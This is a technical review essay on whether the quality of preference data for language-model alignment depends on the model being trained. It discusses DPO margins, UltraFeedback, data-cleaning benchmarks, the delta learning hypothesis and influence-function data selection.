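# Whether the quality of preference data depends on the model being trained

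## Preference pairs, how models learn from them, and what quality can mean

Preference data consist of preference pairs, each containing a prompt and two responses, the better one labelled "chosen" and the worse one "rejected". Developers train language models on large sets of these pairs to bring the models' answers closer to what people want. Usually somebody cleans a set once and many teams then train different models on it, which makes sense if a good pair is good for every model. However, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* that a pair that helps one model may harm another.

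*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes an example pair from a small public dataset. The prompt asks for the sum 62944725 + 438869736559012, with the instruction to reply with the equation only. The chosen response gives the correct sum. The rejected response miscopies both numbers, adds a line of commentary and ends with a wrong total, so the label is clearly right. Gao and colleagues ranked the dataset by difficulty for a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and this pair fell near the point where adding harder pairs starts to make that model worse. A model with 14 billion parameters may still gain from it, so teams training the two models may do well to make different decisions about the pair, even though they agree on which response is better.

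### From comparisons to a training signal

Preference training usually starts from an SFT model, that is, a model after supervised fine-tuning on example answers. In the older procedure, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe before replacing it, the SFT model writes two responses to each prompt and people mark the better one. The developers then train a separate network, the reward model, to give every response a score r that accounts for those choices. The Bradley–Terry formula links scores to choices:

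P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the scores are equal, people are equally likely to prefer either response. If A scores 1 point higher, they prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it scores 3 points higher, about 95%. When a reward model or a judge outside the model being trained supplies the scores, the gap between the chosen and rejected responses is called the explicit margin. In the last stage of the older procedure, reinforcement learning trains the SFT model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty, weighted by a constant β, for moving away from its starting point.

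Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result about that last stage: the best possible model under the penalty takes the probability that the starting model gave each response, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales so that everything sums to one. Solving this for r expresses the reward through two language models. It equals β times the log of the ratio between their probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Since Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, the extra term cancels. Write p for the probability that the model in training gives a response, and q for the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy that is usually the SFT model. Then, for one pair:

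margin = β × [ log( p(chosen) / q(chosen) ) − log( p(rejected) / q(rejected) ) ]

loss = −log σ(margin)

The first logarithm measures how much more likely the chosen response has become since the start of training, and the second does the same for the rejected one. Their difference, scaled by β, is the implicit reward margin. The function σ turns this margin into a Bradley–Terry probability that the chosen response wins, and the negative logarithm makes the loss small when that probability is near one. Zhang and colleagues set β to 0.1 and Gao and colleagues set it to 0.01, so raw margins from the two papers are not comparable.

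Some invented numbers, with β = 0.1, show how the loss behaves. The log-probabilities are those of whole responses, chosen first.

| | Reference model | Model in training | Implicit reward margin | Loss | Weight in the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any model before DPO | any values | the same values | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Model A, partly trained | −40, −35 | −38, −37 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Model B, partly trained | −60, −50 | −65, −51 | −0.4 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

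For model A, the chosen response has gained 2 and the rejected one has lost 2, so the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 2) = 0.4. Model A still gives the rejected response the higher probability (−37 against −38), because the margin measures change from the reference model, not the model's current ranking of the two responses. The margin is also zero for every pair before training begins, so it can't be used to rank pairs until the model has had some preference training.

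The last column comes from the gradient, the direction in which training changes the model. Each step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a strength proportional to σ(−margin). A pair therefore has little effect if the model already orders it well and a large effect if the model orders it wrongly. With the same text and label, the update to model B is about 1.5 times as strong as the update to model A. The formula does not show whether the stronger update improves model B.

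### The dataset behind most of the experiments

Much of the evidence on this question comes from one collection, UltraFeedback-Binarized. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) assembled 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. For each prompt, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from GPT-4 to small open models such as Alpaca-7B, and collected one response from each. GPT-4 then scored all 255,864 responses from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It received the four responses to each prompt together, to keep its scoring consistent, and had to give a reason for every score. Separately, GPT-4 wrote a critique of each response and gave the response an overall score.

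*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) turned the scores into pairs with a method that later work adopted. The response with the highest mean score became the chosen one, and the rejected one was picked at random from the other three. Picking at random, rather than always taking the lowest-scored response, was meant to add variety and make the training task harder. As a result, the explicit margins vary a great deal. An excellent answer may be paired with a hopeless one or with one that is nearly as good. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a newer pipeline that is selective about which responses to compare, still has a judge model score them from 1 to 5 on the same four criteria.

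Preference data are on-policy if the model being trained generated the responses, and off-policy if other models did. UltraFeedback's responses come from a fixed pool of models, so the dataset is usually off-policy for a team that downloads it. The original DPO recipe is on-policy, because the SFT model generates both responses in each pair and also serves as the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues expected that people would want to reuse public datasets instead. When the SFT model behind a dataset is unavailable, they first train the reference model on the chosen responses, which reduces the mismatch between it and the model that generated the data.

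*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) shows how to compare on-policy and off-policy data fairly. Its experiments keep UltraFeedback's prompts, sample two new responses to each from the current model, and label them with PairRM, a model that compares responses. PairRM also relabels the original UltraFeedback pairs, so the two datasets differ in the source of the responses but not in the labeller. A published dataset is off-policy for almost everyone who uses it. On-policy pairs are specific to one model, and they become less typical of that model as training changes it.

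### Win rates and their biases

To find out whether one training set beats another, researchers mostly compare the finished models' answers. Another language model acts as judge: it receives a prompt with two answers and names the better one or declares a tie. The win rate is then

(wins + 0.5 × ties) / (wins + ties + losses)

A win rate is hard to interpret unless the opponent is named. Zhang and colleagues compare each trained model with its own SFT version, so 50% means no improvement. Gao and colleagues use AlpacaEval 2, where the opponent is GPT-4-Turbo. With ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback-Binarized, Zhang and colleagues report a win rate of 78.4% on the AlpacaEval prompts for a Llama-3.1-8B model, while Gao and colleagues report 15.5% for the closely related Llama-3-8B. Most of this difference comes from the choice of opponent.

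Judges also have systematic biases. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reviews studies in which judges favoured an answer because of its position in the prompt, because it was wordy, or because the judge had written it. Judges may prefer their own answers because they favour any text to which they assign a high probability, an explanation that *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) takes from earlier work. To address position bias, Zhang and colleagues run each comparison in both orders and average the results. Self-preference should matter less in their design, since both answers come from versions of the same model.

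The effect of length is harder to remove. A model can win more often just by writing more, and a rule for selecting data can push it to do so. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends towards longer responses. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), as summarized in *RainbowPO* (2024), corrects for length by fitting a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the prompt, the model and the difference in length. It then sets the difference to zero and averages the predictions. The correction raises the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard built from votes by human users, from 0.93 to 0.98.

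The correction does not fully remove the effect of length. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's corrected win rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the length requested in the instructions changed. The regression also requires both long and short answers from every model, and *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check for this. Zhang and colleagues also call their win rates length-controlled, but the control they describe is a cap of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer and a sentence telling the judge to ignore length. They also use one judge for their smaller models and another for their larger ones. *Judging the Judges* (2026) finds that the bias towards wordy answers differs between model families, so a gain of a few points under one judge may not be equivalent to the same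 gain under the other.

### What people mean by a good pair

Someone who calls a preference pair good may mean that its label is right, that its responses are well written, or that training on it improves the model. Papers on data selection switch between these meanings, which causes much of the disagreement about whether quality depends on the model being trained.

Labels can be plainly wrong. Argilla, a company that makes annotation tools, sorted UltraFeedback by score and found chosen responses with the top overall score of 10 next to highly negative critiques. It narrowed the problem to about 2,000 examples. Other labels are right by one standard and wrong by another. *Helpful or Safe?* rescored 500 random UltraFeedback pairs with three scorers. Two general-purpose reward models preferred the chosen response in 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs, while a scorer trained on safety data did so in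 only 45.2%. Many prompts presumably raise no safety issue, so the low figure probably mixes real conflicts of value with noise. A label has to be judged by some criterion, but once that criterion is fixed, whether the label is right doesn't depend on which model will train on the pair.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) separates the effect of good responses from the effect of good labels. It built subsets of UltraFeedback, each with 10,000 prompts, using responses from only the highest-scoring, middling or lowest-scoring models. Training on any of these subsets gave about the same overall performance. The paper concludes that GPT-4's decisions about which response was better mattered more than the strength of the models that wrote the responses. This suggests that a pair of mediocre responses can be useful if its label is sound.

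Training value is how much training on a pair improves a given model on a given goal. Because the definition names a model, training value could differ between models, but how much it does must be measured. It can also differ from the other two meanings of quality. In the addition pair, the label is right and the chosen response is flawless, yet the pair's value to a 7-billion-parameter model is doubtful. To test whether wrong labels could explain the damage done by hard pairs, Gao and colleagues flipped the labels on the hardest 40% of a dataset. Flipping should have helped if most of those labels were wrong, but the damage remained. A minority of the labels could still be wrong, and two of the three hardest pairs that the paper prints are mislabeled.

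Those who hold that quality belongs to the data are mainly concerned with labels and responses. They filter pairs by scores from outside the model and expect the pairs they keep to have training value, whichever model is trained on them. Those who hold that quality depends on the model are concerned with training value, and they can accept that the label in the addition example is correct for every model. A third position is that training value has a shared part, which all models gain from a pair, and a model-specific part, which only some do. The disagreement is over how well a correct label and good responses predict training value, and whether they predict it equally well for every model.

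## The view that quality belongs to the data

Suppose the addition problem had come with its labels swapped, so that the wrong total was the chosen response. Learning to prefer that response seems unlikely to help any model. The same goes for a confident falsehood, or for a prompt too vague to have a good response. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) formalize this intuition by treating a preference dataset as a mixture in which a share α of the pairs comes from a low-quality distribution and the rest from a high-quality one. A low-quality pair has an unreliable label, a poor prompt or poor responses. Cleaning means removing or correcting those pairs, and the definition does not refer to the model that will be trained on the data.

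The view also has practical advantages. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) estimates that GPT-4o's annotations for the public dataset of some 270,000 pairs behind Tülu 3, a family of open models, cost about $10,000. Teams that download the dataset pay nothing for the annotations, whereas a score computed from the model being trained must be recomputed for every model. A fixed dataset also makes experiments comparable. If two teams train the same model on the same pairs by different methods, the data cannot explain the difference in results. If models tend to learn pairs in a similar order, as some evidence suggests, one selection should also serve them all fairly well.

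### How much of the data is wrong

*Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, 2025) cites an estimate from a 2024 paper by Yang Gao, Dana Alon and Donald Metzler that 20–40% of the data used to align models with human preferences is noisy. Removing noise doesn't always help much. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias ranked about 8,500 pairs of short summaries by their estimated harm to a small reward model and removed the worst 10%. The model's accuracy rose by at most 1.5%, which was not statistically significant.

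Researchers rarely have a true label to check against, so they usually measure noise by how often a second judge disagrees with the first. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) ran a reward model over five public datasets. In four of them (the Tülu 3 data, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and a mixture called ORPO), it scored the chosen response higher in only 70–80% of pairs. Agreement was higher in the fifth, Code-Preference-Pairs, whose makers created the rejected responses by putting bugs into working code.

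A disagreement rate of 20–30% does not mean that 20–30% of the labels are wrong. If every label in a dataset is right and the reward model picks the better response three times out of four, it will disagree with a quarter of the labels and be wrong each time. Such accuracy is realistic. Djuhera and colleagues note that the reward model published with UltraFeedback reached only 66–71%, and that human agreement with the dataset was 59–68%. Near-ties add to the disagreement because reasonable judges can prefer either response.

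Yeh and Li accept that, without true labels, they can't count the bad pairs that a filter misses or the good pairs that it throws away. But they can train a model on the remaining pairs and see whether it improves. Their test of quality therefore requires a model, even though their definition of quality doesn't.

### Filtering with outside scores

The simplest filter uses a language model as judge. In Yeh and Li's version, GPT-4o receives a prompt and its two responses in random order, and scores each from 1 to 10 based on qualities such as accuracy, relevance and harmlessness. If the rejected response scores higher, the filter marks the label as wrong. It then either deletes the pair or swaps the labels.

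Reward models can also identify mislabeled pairs in two ways. The first is to train eight reward models on the dataset itself, each with a different random seed, and average their explicit margins for each pair. These models learn the general pattern of preferences in the data, so a very low or negative margin marks a pair that goes against that pattern. The filter treats the 10–40% of pairs with the lowest margins as mislabeled. The second is to take a vote among six public reward models. Each votes against a pair if it scores the rejected response higher, and the filter acts on either a unanimous or a majority vote.

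Yeh and Li's benchmark, PrefCleanBench, compares 13 methods, counting deletion and swapping separately. Besides these filters, it includes some rules of thumb. One keeps the 6,000 prompts that a tagging model gives the most topic tags, treating the number of tags as a sign of complexity. Another measures how much the prompt helps Llama3-8B predict the response. Llama3-8B is also the model trained in the main experiment, so in that experiment the score depends on the model being trained.

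The main experiment applies each method to four datasets: UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2, Anthropic-HH (crowdworkers' choices between chatbot replies) and PKU-SafeRLHF (which focuses on safety). After cleaning each dataset, Yeh and Li fine-tune Llama3-8B on the remaining chosen responses, train it with DPO on the remaining pairs, and compare it with a copy trained on the full dataset. They use GPT-4o to compare the two models' answers to 200 test prompts, and score the answers with a reward model that was not used in the cleaning. The "win-tie rate" from GPT-4o's comparisons counts ties as successes, so a model that has not improved could score above 50%, which makes the rate harder to interpret than the average reward.

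Deleting the pairs that lost a majority vote gave the highest average reward on all four datasets. The reward rose from 6.00 to 7.29 on Anthropic-HH and from 4.11 to 4.25 on UltraFeedback. Swapping labels usually did worse than deleting. On PKU-SafeRLHF, deletion raised the average reward from 6.32 to 8.48, while swapping the labels of the same pairs cut it to 3.18. To find out why, Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the vote had marked. Many had prompts with too little content to answer well, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product information. Swapping labels can't fix these pairs, and some of the marked labels were already correct.

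These results support the view that quality belongs to the data. Six reward models, none of them built specifically for Llama3-8B, identified pairs whose removal improved its results. But the other results are less consistent. Only three of the 13 methods raised the average reward on UltraFeedback. Yeh and Li report that removing 20–30% of the data works best, yet on UltraFeedback the filter based on reward gaps did worse the more it removed, and always did worse than no cleaning.

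On PKU-SafeRLHF, deleting only the pairs that all six reward models voted against lowered the average reward from 6.32 to 3.27, while deleting a larger set that included those pairs raised it to 8.48. This is odd because, if wrong labels were the main problem, the pairs with a unanimous vote against them should be the safest to delete. Large differences between training runs might explain the result. If so, the smaller gains in the benchmark also deserve some caution.

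### Whether one cleaned dataset suits many models

The most important part of PrefCleanBench for the question of model dependence is its test on four other base models, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, phi-2 and Llama3.2-1B. Yeh and Li ran this test for only the two of the 13 methods that they judged best on Llama3-8B, which were deletion after a majority vote and the filter that counts topic tags. The table shows how many of the five models, including Llama3-8B, had a higher average reward after training on the cleaned data than on the uncleaned data, and how many did better with the vote than with the tags.

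| Dataset | Improved by majority vote | Improved by tag filter | Vote better than tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| UltraFeedback | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The two methods rank in the same order in 16 of the 20 comparisons, so their order mostly holds across architectures. The benchmark doesn't show whether the same is true of the other eleven methods. On Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, the majority vote helped every model, as expected if it removes pairs that are bad for all of them. On HelpSteer2, the same cleaned data raised Llama3-8B from 6.51 to 6.83 and lowered phi-2 from 4.49 to 4.19. That could be a real difference between the models, but the changes are small and Yeh and Li report single figures without error bars. The order of the filters also depends on the training method. With KTO and rDPO, two alternatives to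 DPO, Llama3-8B generally did better with the tag filter.

Djuhera and colleagues offer stronger evidence. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same examples, then trained each model separately on each of their five datasets. They repeated this training after deleting every pair in which their reward model scored the rejected response higher than the chosen one. The average score over 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and instruction-following rose in all ten cases, by between 0.5 and 1.5 points, but Llama gained most on UltraFeedback and Qwen on HelpSteer2.

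Djuhera and colleagues also built a new dataset, UltraMix, from all five. A language model rated every prompt for quality and difficulty and assigned it to a type of task. The researchers kept a pair if its prompt was rated good or excellent and not rated very easy, its chosen response outscored the rejected one, and the chosen response's reward was above a cutoff. The cutoff was the 25th percentile for most datasets and the 80th for the code pairs, which would otherwise have taken up too much of the mixture. Removing duplicates left 170,000 pairs. Models trained on these were weak at coding and following instructions, so the researchers added 17,000 pairs on mathematics and code and then 3,000 on information-seeking and reasoning.

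The resulting dataset is 30% smaller than the Tülu 3 dataset, the best of the original five, but it beat that dataset by 1.1 to 2.5 points on all eight models that Djuhera and colleagues trained. The models came from several developers and ranged from 1 to 8 billion parameters. This is probably the best evidence that a single curated dataset can serve many models. The comparison slightly favors the new dataset, because the additions were a response to weak scores on the same benchmarks. But those scores came from the Llama and Qwen models, and the other six gained as well.

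Correct labels alone did not make the best dataset. When Djuhera and colleagues filtered the combined data only by the order of the two responses, Llama averaged 51.7, below its 54.0 on the unfiltered Tülu 3 data and 56.0 on UltraMix. Prompt quality and the balance of tasks evidently matter too. These are also properties of the data, so the result is consistent with the view. A harder problem for the view is that the experiment compares whole datasets. UltraMix could be the best of the six for every model and still contain thousands of pairs that help some models and harm others.

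### A good chosen response or a wide gap

If quality is in the data, it should be possible to say which feature of a pair carries it. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that it is mainly the quality of the chosen response. Their argument starts from a formula for the model that DPO would produce if it could minimize its loss perfectly. For a given prompt, let w(y) be the frequency of response y among the chosen responses and l(y) its frequency among the rejected ones. As before, p is the trained model's probability and q the reference model's. Then

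p(y) ∝ q(y) × [ w(y) / l(y) ]^(1/β)

The formula assumes that the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently. For two responses A and B, the data then contain "A over B" with frequency w(A)l(B) and "B over A" with frequency w(B)l(A). The loss is lowest when the model's Bradley–Terry probability equals the share of these pairs that A wins, so the implicit reward margin of A over B must equal log[ w(A)l(B) / (w(B)l(A)) ]. Writing out the margin and solving for p gives the formula. With β at 0.1, the exponent is 10, so a response twice as common among the chosen as among the rejected has its weight multiplied by 1,024 before rescaling.

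Pan and colleagues conclude that DPO can't promote an excellent response that never appears in the data, so the chosen responses limit what the model can learn. They also conclude that the rejected responses matter less, because two quite different sets of them give similar ratios if they differ only where chosen responses are rare.

Their experiments fit this. They collected five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts and ranked the five with a reward model. All training started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which has a length-controlled win rate of 12.7% on AlpacaEval 2. When the rejected response was always the worst of the five, improving the chosen response from second-worst to best raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the chosen response was always the best, worsening the rejected one from second-best to worst raised the win rate only from 33.6% to 36.5%. A further test separated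 the quality of the chosen responses from the gap in quality between chosen and rejected ones. Better chosen responses with a similar gap added 7.1 to 8.7 points, while a wider gap with identical chosen responses added 0.8 to 1.4.

Geng and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Their delta learning hypothesis is that a model can improve by learning the difference between two responses, even when neither is better than what it already writes. They had Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters answer the Tülu 3 prompts, and always labelled the larger model's response as chosen. GPT-4o rated these chosen responses at 3.98 out of 5 on average, against 4.44 for those in the original data. Training Tülu-3-8B-SFT on the weak pairs still raised its average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data. The same method also worked as well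 as the developers' own preference data for a second model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT.

In a toy experiment, Geng and colleagues started with a model that wrote about six bold section headings per answer. Fine-tuning it on answers with three headings reduced the number to about four. DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two raised it to 81. When both answers had three headings, almost nothing changed. No answer in the training data had close to 81 headings, so the model must have learned to write more headings and continued past the number in the preferred answers. Pan and colleagues' first conclusion holds if the probability of each response can change independently, but in a neural network it can't, because every update changes parameters that all responses share.

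Both groups trained the same base model, so differences between models can't explain the disagreement. Geng and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen response matters up to roughly the level of the model being trained, and little above it. Pan and colleagues' lower tiers may well have been below that level, since many UltraFeedback responses come from old and weak models. That would explain part of the disagreement but not all of it, because Geng and colleagues' model reached 36.1 on AlpacaEval 2 with weak pairs, about as high as Pan and colleagues got with their best chosen responses.

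Pan and colleagues state their claim without reference to the model being trained, as if a reward model could rank chosen responses once and the ranking would hold for every model. But their formula includes the reference model. The data multiply every model's probabilities by the same ratios, so the resulting probabilities still depend on the initial ones. They trained only one model, so it is an open question whether higher-quality chosen responses would help other models as much.

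The delta learning hypothesis relies more explicitly on the model being trained. The gap between two responses is a property of the pair, but how good the chosen response must be depends on the model. When the chosen responses came from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which is much weaker than Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the gain was only 2.1 points, less than the gap would predict.

The same dependence appears in the proof that Geng and colleagues give for a simpler case, logistic regression. A student learns to prefer the labels of one teacher over those of a weaker one. Let c, r and s be the alignment of the better teacher, the weaker teacher and the student with the truth, where 1 is perfect. With the right amount of training, the student very probably improves if

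(c − r)(1 − s²) > s × overlap

The overlap measures how closely the errors in the difference between the teachers align with the student's errors. The same two teachers can therefore help one student and harm another. Geng and colleagues also show that when there are many dimensions, the overlap is usually close to zero, so most pairs of teachers help any given student. On this account, a good gap between teachers helps nearly every student, but the exceptions depend on the student.

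### Correct labels that do harm

Geng and colleagues' own experiments may contain two such exceptions. They paired the responses of seven Qwen models in all 21 combinations, always preferring the larger model's response. Tülu-3-8B-SFT got worse when trained on two of these datasets, one pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32-billion model and the other pairing it with the 14-billion model. Training made both the preferred and the rejected responses less likely. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is particularly damaging when both responses are much better than what the model can write, because the model is then unlearning good behaviour. Someone who holds that quality belongs to the data could plausibly reply that many of these labels may be wrong, since they were based on model size alone and the larger of two strong models must often have written the worse answer.

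That reply does not work for Code-Preference-Pairs. Its rejected responses are working programs with bugs added, so the labels should be right almost by construction. Djuhera and colleagues found that training on it raised scores on HumanEval, a test of short programs, from 57.9 to 70.7 for Llama and from 72.7 to 84.5 for Qwen. But Llama's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 55.0 to 45.1. Deleting the few pairs whose labels did not match the reward model's scores raised it only to 45.5.

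The pairs, their labels and their narrowness were the same for every model, so they can't explain why some models got worse and others got better. A dataset containing only code may well damage other skills, but Qwen rose from 59.2 to 59.6 on the same science questions after fine-tuning on the same examples with the same DPO settings. Among the smaller models, the average over all 14 benchmarks fell from 34.0 to 32.6 for SmolLM-2 (1.7 billion parameters) and rose from 33.3 to 35.3 for OLMo-2 (1 billion).

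## The view that quality depends on the model

Code-Preference-Pairs affected Llama and Qwen unevenly, but that is a result about a whole dataset, and Zhang and colleagues' claim is about single pairs. To support it, they need a way to measure the training value of one pair for one model, and evidence that this value differs enough between models to matter.

### Leaving one pair out

The most direct way to measure a pair's training value is to train the model twice, once with the pair and once without it. Zhang and colleagues start from this comparison, the leave-one-out effect:

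effect of pair d = v(model trained on all pairs) − v(model trained on all pairs except d)

Here v measures performance on validation data, pairs that the model does not train on. If a higher v is better, a positive effect means the pair helped. The effect depends on the model, but also on the validation data and the rest of the training set. A useful pair has almost no effect if the model can learn the same thing from a hundred other pairs.

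Exact values are out of reach. The main training set in the paper contains 48,908 pairs, so the researchers would have to train each model 48,909 times. The influence function gives an estimate from a single trained model instead. Frank Hampel developed it for statistics in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017. Suppose that one training example counted very slightly more than the others. The parameters that minimize the training loss would shift a little, and the validation loss would shift with them. Calculus gives the size of that shift without any retraining:

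influence of d = (validation gradient) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of d)

The gradient of d is the rate at which the loss on d changes as each parameter increases, and the validation gradient is the same for the average loss on the validation pairs. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that measures how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks a gradient most in the directions where the loss curves most, because a little extra weight on one example can't move the parameters far in those directions. Zhang and colleagues choose the signs so that a pair with positive influence reduces the validation loss, though some other studies use the opposite convention.

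For a model with a billion parameters, the Hessian has 10¹⁸ entries. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace it with the identity matrix, a common shortcut that treats the loss as curving equally in every direction. The influence is then the dot product of the two gradients.

An invented example with two parameters and a learning rate of 0.1 shows how a preference pair with the same text and label can lower validation loss in one model and raise it in another. The validation gradient is (2, 1) in both models, but the pair's gradient is (1, 1) in model A and (−1, 1) in model B. A training step on the pair moves the parameters by −0.1 times the pair's gradient, so the validation loss changes by about −0.1 times the dot product of the two gradients. In model A, the dot product is 2 + 1 = 3, and the loss falls by about 0.3. In model B, it is −2 + 1 = −1, and the loss rises by about 0.1.

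The shortcut predicts the effect of one more training step on the pair, whereas the leave-one-out effect concerns a whole training run. The shortcut also leaves out curvature, which can reverse the sign. In the example, if the loss in model B curves four times as sharply in the first direction as in the second, the full formula divides the first product by four. The result is −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, so the pair counts as helpful.

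Fein and Aranguiz-Dias tested the shortcut on their small reward model against a version that estimates the Hessian for the 0.12% of parameters they had trained. When they removed the 30% of pairs the shortcut ranked as most helpful, the reward model's accuracy fell to chance. Removing the same share by the Hessian-based ranking left accuracy at about 56%, so the shortcut was better at finding helpful pairs. But it was worse at finding harmful pairs. Removing the pairs it ranked lowest worked about as well as removing pairs at random. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suspect that harmful pairs lie where the loss curves steeply, and the shortcut discards information about curvature.

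This result is shaky. The two rankings had nearly the same pairs at the bottom, so it is odd that filtering by only one of them beat removing pairs at random, and the differences were small for a test set of 1,000 pairs. But if the result also holds for DPO, the shortcut is least reliable at the low end of the ranking, where harmful pairs would be filtered out.

### Influence under DPO

For DPO, the gradient of a pair has a simple form. Let g be the gradient of the log-probability that the model gives to a response. The direction g(chosen) − g(rejected) is the one in which the model's preference for the chosen response grows fastest. Zhang and colleagues put the DPO loss into the dot product and obtain

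influence of d = β² × σ(−margin of d) × V · [g(chosen) − g(rejected)]

where V is the average, over all validation pairs, of σ(−margin) × [g(chosen) − g(rejected)]. The influence is positive if a step that favors the chosen response in pair d also tends to favor the chosen responses in the validation pairs.

The formula does not account for how well the responses are written. Two excellent responses have no influence if the difference between them is unrelated to the differences in the validation set. This fits Geng and colleagues' finding that models can learn from the gap between two mediocre responses. The formula also defines help narrowly. Because the validation pairs here come from UltraFeedback, a helpful pair is one that brings the model closer to GPT-4's judgments.

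The score depends on the model in three places. One is the weight σ(−margin), also used in the DPO update, which falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to about 0.018 at a margin of 4. The other two are the direction of the pair and the direction V, because both consist of that model's gradients.

The same derivation works for SLiC, an alternative to DPO that Zhang and colleagues also use. Its loss for a pair falls to zero once the margin exceeds 1, so the pair then has exactly zero influence.

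### The probing experiment

If influence measures training value, the pairs with the highest influence should be the best to train on. Zhang and colleagues tested this on two small models, Qwen3-0.6B-Base and Llama-3.2-1B. They drew 5,000 training pairs, 3,000 validation pairs and 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained each model with DPO on the 5,000 pairs for five epochs (passes through the data). After each epoch, they computed the influence of every training pair and sorted the pairs into thirds by influence. They then continued training from that checkpoint, using only one third at a time, and tracked the loss and the average margin on the test pairs.

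As the low scores predicted, the model trained on the lowest third learned to favor the wrong responses. Its training loss fell, but its test loss rose and its average test margin dropped below zero. With the middle third, the test loss fell steadily and the margin grew. Unexpectedly, with the highest third, the test loss fell at first and then rose, while the average margin kept growing.

The average margin and the average loss can rise together, even though a larger margin always means a smaller loss for a single pair. Suppose two test pairs both have a margin of 0.5, which gives an average loss of 0.47. If further training moves the margins to 4 and −1, the average margin rises to 1.5, but the average loss also rises, to 0.67. The loss on the first pair had little room to fall, while the loss on the second grew a lot. Zhang and colleagues infer that training on the highest third makes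 the model very confident about a few pairs at the expense of many others, which is a form of overfitting.

They conclude that the pairs with mid-range influence are the most valuable. This pattern appeared in both models, and again when the researchers replaced the thirds with overlapping groups that each held 60% of the pairs. Their truncated influence function (TIF) keeps a pair only if its influence lies between two cutoffs, which are percentiles of the scores for the model in question.

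Zhang and colleagues also applied exact TIF to the full training set for one model, Pythia-410M. On AlpacaEval, the model trained on the selected pairs beat its SFT version on 86.2% of prompts, compared with 73.5% after training on all the pairs and 76.6% after training on a random 56% of them. The subset TIF selected was therefore better than the random one. A run that dropped only the lowest-scoring pairs would show whether dropping the highest-scoring ones contributed to the improvement.

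### Whether middling pairs are worth more

Dropping the pairs with the highest influence is the most original part of TIF and also the least well supported. Training on the highest third did lower the test loss at first, and the influence function predicts only this initial drop, because it estimates the effect of a small change. Pairs with high influence all point roughly along V, so their steps add up instead of cancelling, and the same number of steps probably moves the model further than it would with pairs of medium influence. If so, the highest third may just need a shorter run or a lower learning rate. A fairer comparison would stop each run at its lowest test loss.

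The researchers split up the 5,000 pairs after the model had already trained on all of them between one and five times. The experiment therefore shows which third is best to repeat, and a different third could be best for a first pass through the data.

Another problem is that the middle range includes pairs that may not be valuable. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues note that well-learned pairs have an influence near zero and fall in this range. They count these pairs as high-quality data, but by the same measure, a pair with an influence near zero has almost no training value. The middle range also includes pairs whose direction is unrelated to V. These pairs are not necessarily valuable, but they are safe to train on, which may be part of the reason the test loss fell so smoothly.

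Zhang and colleagues explain the result by noise in the validation labels. Preferences are partly subjective, so the validation gradient is an imperfect guide to what people want. Their appendix turns this into a short derivation. If a share η of the validation pairs is corrupt, the observed influence of a training pair is its true influence plus an error. The spread of the error grows with η and with the length of the pair's gradient. If the error is independent of the true influence, then

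correlation between true and observed influence = √[ S / (S + N) ]

where S is the variance of the true scores and N the variance of the errors. More corruption means a larger N and a lower correlation, so fewer of the pairs with the highest observed scores really belong at the top. Zhang and colleagues add that the same holds at the bottom, and infer that choosing from the middle tends to be more reliable.

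The derivation shows that top scores become less reliable, but the inference about the middle doesn't follow. Noise makes every part of the ranking less reliable, and in simple cases it affects the middle most. If the true scores and the errors are normally distributed with equal variance, about 66% of the pairs observed in the top third truly belong there, compared with about 45% of those observed in the middle third. This is because errors can move a pair out of the middle third in either direction, but out of the top third only downwards. The difference would probably be smaller if errors grew with gradient length, since pairs with long gradients are more common at the extremes.

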